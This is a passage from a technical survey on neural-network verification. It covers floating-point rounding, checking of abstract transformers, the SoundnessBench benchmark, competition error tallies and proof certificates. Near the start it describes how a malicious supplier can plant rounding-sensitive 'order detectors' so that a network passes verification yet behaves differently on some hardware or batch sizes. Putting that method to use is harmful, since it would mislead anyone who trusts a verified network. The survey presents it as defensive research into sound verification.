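The easiest of the order detectors repeats a pattern 15 times: four terms of 2^51, a 1, and four terms of −2^51. Adding the terms from left to right gives 0 because of rounding, while the exact sum is 15. The table gives the accuracy of the network with this detector in eight environments, using the PyTorch and Flux libraries.

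| Environment | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

In three of the four rows, changing only the number of images processed together switched the hidden behaviour on or off.

Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. All ten found the detector in the table. Outward rounding helps here because each repetition of the pattern widens the interval by 2, so the final interval is [0, 30], which includes both 0 and 15. None of the ten found the detector with 512 ones or another that responds to a change of precision. Only DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and RefinePoly found a detector of intermediate difficulty. Szász and colleagues attribute their success to luck, since no theorem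 guarantees it.

The detector with 512 ones never switched on in the eight environments, but the other detectors did in at least one. These results show that a malicious supplier could pass off a bad network as a verified one. The attack relies on weights chosen to magnify rounding errors, so it isn't evidence that ordinary trained networks often violate their proofs.

### Covering every order of addition

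Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest or largest floating-point sum is NP-hard, and they prove that simply sorting the terms in decreasing order is not enough. However, a sound analysis needs only a range that contains the results of all orders, and a standard error estimate provides one. Let δ be the largest relative error of one addition, which is 2^−24 in single precision and 2^−53 in double precision. In a sum of n terms, each term passes through at most n − 1 additions. Whatever the order, the error is therefore at most about

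(n − 1)·δ·S,

where S is the sum of the absolute values of the terms. For the detector with 512 ones, this gives a margin of about 1,026 on either side of 512, so the range includes 0. For an ordinary neuron with 1,000 terms and S = 100, the margin in single precision is about 0.006. (Rounding the products adds slightly to it.)

An analyser could add such a margin at every affine assignment. The margins would pass through later layers like any other uncertainty, and in a deep network they might become too large for a useful proof. The formula also fails for libraries that compute convolutions by a different method, such as Fourier transforms.

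If the order of addition is known and never changes, no margin is needed. Whenever a ≤ b, the rounded a is at most the rounded b, so an interval analyser that performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and with the same rounding, gets sound bounds for the machine that runs the network. The table compares the three situations.

| What the proof should cover | Arithmetic that makes interval analysis sound |
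|---|---|
| The ideal network | Outward rounding, in any order |
| A machine with a known, fixed order | The machine's own operations, order and rounding |
| Machines that may use any order | Outward rounding plus a margin for every order |

Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point to fixed-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits after the point and a known limit on rounding error. They add like whole numbers, so the order of addition doesn't matter unless a sum becomes too large to store. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) instead verifies the floating-point program that implements the network.

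### An approximation theorem for floating-point networks

The interval approximation theorems described earlier assume real arithmetic, and their proofs fail in floating point. One proof uses a small network that returns the smaller of two numbers, but rounding makes it give a wrong answer when one number is 1 and the other is tiny. Another proof needs a weight that may be too large for a computer to store.

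Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, prove a new theorem that takes these problems into account. Let f be any function of inputs between −1 and 1, and let f̂ be the same function with its result rounded to the nearest floating-point number. Then there is a floating-point ReLU network n such that, for every box B of floating-point inputs in this range,

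n#(B) = [min f̂, max f̂],

where the minimum and maximum are over B. The theorem also covers other common activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, if the computer rounds their results correctly.

This is stronger than the theorem for real numbers, which requires a continuous function and allows an error δ. The stronger result is possible because there are only finitely many floating-point inputs, so the network has to be right on only finitely many boxes. The proof that no single network can be verified right up to the boundary between classes relies on continuity, so it doesn't apply to floating-point arithmetic.

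The theorem holds even for networks without ReLUs. Over the reals, such a network computes only an affine function. In single precision, however, (x + 2^24) − 2^24 is a step function for positive x, because the addition rounds x to an even whole number. Rounding therefore supplies the nonlinearity that normally comes from ReLUs. Hwang and colleagues conclude that loop-free programs with only floating-point addition and multiplication can reproduce any floating-point program that always stops, as long as its inputs are finite, and can do so in a form that interval analysis handles without any loss.

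The theorem is a limited reply to the attacks. It shows that a network can be both accurate and provably robust despite rounding, but it assumes that the machine always adds from left to right, so it doesn't cover machines that change the order. It also doesn't show how to train such a network at a reasonable size.

### Checking a transformer with a solver

The soundness proofs for intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds are short, but people still make mistakes when they design new transformers. If someone forgets the constant in DeepPoly's upper line and writes u·x/(u − l) instead of u·(x − l)/(u − l), the bounds in the example program become x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 and x6 ≤ 0.5·x4. Then x7 is at most x1, and the analysis gives the false bound x13 ≤ 2, although the input (1, 0.5) produces x13 = 3.

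ConstraintFlow, the language for describing analyses one neuron at a time, lets a checker catch such errors automatically. Its user states what an abstract element means and how each transformer changes it. For example, in Singh and colleagues' description of DeepPoly, a neuron's value must satisfy both l ≤ x ≤ u and L ≤ x ≤ U. The checker can then use a solver to search for a counterexample, a set of values that satisfy the constraints before a statement but violate them after it. If the solver proves that none exists, the transformer is sound.

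For the upper line of an unstable ReLU, the question is whether any numbers satisfy

l < 0 < u, l ≤ x ≤ u and max(0, x) > u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The solver can consider the two branches of the maximum separately and multiply the last inequality by u − l, which is positive:

- If x < 0, the inequality becomes 0 > u·(x − l). This is impossible because u is positive and x − l is not negative.
- If x ≥ 0, it becomes x·(u − l) > u·(x − l), which simplifies to x > u. This contradicts x ≤ u.

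The lower line λ·x, with λ between 0 and 1, passes in the same way. For the faulty upper line, the solver finds a counterexample such as l = −2, u = 2 and x = −1, where the ReLU returns 0 but the line has the value −0.5.

These formulas contain only additions, multiplications and comparisons of real numbers, and known algorithms can decide every such formula. Sigmoid and tanh contain exponentials, for which solvers are less reliable. Back-substitution repeats a step an unknown number of times, so its check uses induction, like the earlier proof.

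*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* builds a checker of this kind for ConstraintFlow. The checker uses a symbolic network, in which the neurons' values and bounds are unknowns, so a successful check covers networks of any architecture. By contrast, running an analyser on many networks can only find errors that those networks trigger.

The result of the check depends on which points the abstract element is defined to represent. The original DeepPoly cannot always store 0 as the lower bound of a ReLU output, as explained earlier, but the ConstraintFlow version can because its numeric bounds also restrict those points.

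### Transformers written by language models

Since 2025, researchers have also used language models to write transformers, and a program then checks them. The soundness of an accepted transformer depends on the checker, not on how often the model makes mistakes. If a model proposes the lower line 0.5·x + 0.1 for a ReLU, the checker can reject it with the counterexample x = 0, where the ReLU returns 0 and the line is at 0.1. Given this counterexample, the model might next propose 0.5·x, which is sound.

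Because a sound transformer can still be useless, the search also needs a measure of precision, such as the area between the two lines.

A checked transformer must still be translated into a program that processes whole layers. Singh and colleagues prove that Neuton's translation preserves the meaning of a ConstraintFlow description. Neither this proof nor Singh and colleagues' proof for Scepter covers GPU rounding or mistakes in the code that carries out the translation.

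### Tests with known answers

Programming errors are hard to notice because the correct answer to a difficult verification problem is usually unknown. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of image-classifying transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later found that the result was unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

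SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. The counterexamples have to be hard to find, because most verifiers begin with a quick search for one. If the search succeeds, the verifier stops without running the code that constructs proofs.

To plant a counterexample, Zhou and colleagues choose a random input in the region around an image and train the network to misclassify it. They also use adversarial training to make the network classify the rest of the region correctly. These goals conflict, so the method needs two adjustments. It stops increasing the wrong class's lead at the planted input once that lead reaches a set margin, since a large lead would make the input easier to find. It also reuses attacks from recent rounds, because otherwise each new attack can undo what the network learned from earlier ones.

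The benchmark's creators then discard any planted input that a stronger search finds or that the network classifies correctly. The resulting benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it revealed errors in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of its creators also develop α,β-CROWN.

The benchmark mixes these properties with ordinary ones so that developers cannot assume that every property is false. The version in the 2025 competition lacked this protection. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every property in that version is false, so any claimed proof probably indicates an error. This makes errors easy to recognise, but developers could stop their tools from claiming proofs on this benchmark.

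The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark also has known answers, because it builds its networks from logic puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without. The construction is much like the one in the NP-completeness proof described earlier, so a violation exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The puzzles have between 2 and 100 variables, and each network has only one hidden layer, so this benchmark doesn't test the code for convolutions or deep networks.

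A simpler test compares an analyser's bounds with real runs. With the faulty upper line above, the analyser bounds x5 by 1, but running the network on (1, 0.5) gives x5 = 1.5, which exposes the error. The competition entry ACT includes a check of this kind. Such a check can find an error in any layer without a counterexample to the whole property, but only if a sampled run goes outside the bounds.

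### Errors in the 2026 competition

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so one error cancels 15 correct answers. If tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list the number of incorrect results or missing counterexamples for each tool in the regular track:

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Problems solved |
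|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools had none. They include PyRAT and Vibecheck, the tool written with an AI coding agent.

These numbers don't measure false proofs directly. Agate's developer explains that a late programming error made the tool write invalid counterexamples. On the aircraft benchmark, for example, 47 properties were false and Agate received 46 penalties, so it may have found most of the violations and then reported them wrongly.

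False proofs can also go unnoticed in benchmark scoring when no other tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox only samples inputs and searches for the smallest and largest outputs. If it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds, although its developer acknowledges that this is unsound. On the image generator benchmark, it received credit for nine proofs, while no other tool proved more than eight properties. It also received two penalties there, matching the two violations that it missed and other tools found.

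Rounding makes even counterexamples hard to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the property or came within a small tolerance of violating it, which can make a true property appear false. In the example program, x13 ≥ 1 always holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, any value below 1.0001 would count as a violation, so the input (0, 0), where x13 = 1, would be accepted as a counterexample.

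Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to lie exactly within the input region, and the judges have run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software. If the output violates the property only up to a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool receives no penalty, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' run also involves rounding, so the verdict in borderline cases still depends on the software.

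### Proof certificates

Others can check a claimed violation using a counterexample, and a claimed proof using a proof certificate, without trusting the verifier. For branch and bound, the certificate can be a list of cases with a few numbers for each, which others can use to check that the property holds in that case.

In the example program, x13 equals 1 + x4 in the case x3 ≤ 0 and x4 ≥ 0. The certificate for this case needs only the number 1, which multiplies the constraint x4 ≥ 0:

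x13 = 1 + 1·x4 ≥ 1.

A checker confirms that the two sides are equal, that the multiplier is not negative, and that the cases together cover every input. It doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases or found the multiplier. The checker can use exact fractions, which removes rounding from the check but not from the deployed network.

The checker can be a much smaller program than the verifier, but a certificate can be very large because the number of cases can grow exponentially. Zhou and colleagues also note that existing methods for producing certificates are specific to particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues say that a long-term goal of the competition is to require certificates for all claimed proofs.

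### Machine-checked analysers

One can prove once that the analyser's code is correct instead of checking each result. Researchers have done this for a robustness certifier written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The certifier uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's outputs can change. In the example program, x13 is 3 at the input (1, 0.5) and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so moving the input by less than 3/2 = 1.5 cannot make x13 negative.

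A certifier that relies on a Lipschitz constant is unsound if the constant it uses is too small. Power iteration, a common method for estimating how much a matrix can stretch a vector, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. A machine-checked proof prevents this mistake because it requires a true upper bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the further problem that the network runs in floating point.

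Researchers using other proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical proof, have mostly formalised the networks themselves. One project in Isabelle can import a trained feedforward network and prove properties of it. Another, in Coq, converts a ReLU network into a single piecewise linear function and proves that the two are equal. TorchLean checks certificates for interval and linear bounds in Lean. It also defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so theorems can take rounding into account.

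The table compares these methods with the automatic checks above.

| Method | What the proof covers | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| ConstraintFlow checker | The transformers, over the reals, for any network | The solver, the code that runs the analysis, and all rounding |
| Certificate for one result | One property of one ideal network | The checker, the conversion of the network file, and the network's rounding |
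| Certifier in Dafny | The certifier's code | Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the network's rounding |
| Networks in Isabelle or Coq | A mathematical model of the network | The proof assistant, the import of the network, and the network's rounding |
| TorchLean | Bounds for a network defined in Lean | Lean, and the match between Lean's arithmetic and the machine's |
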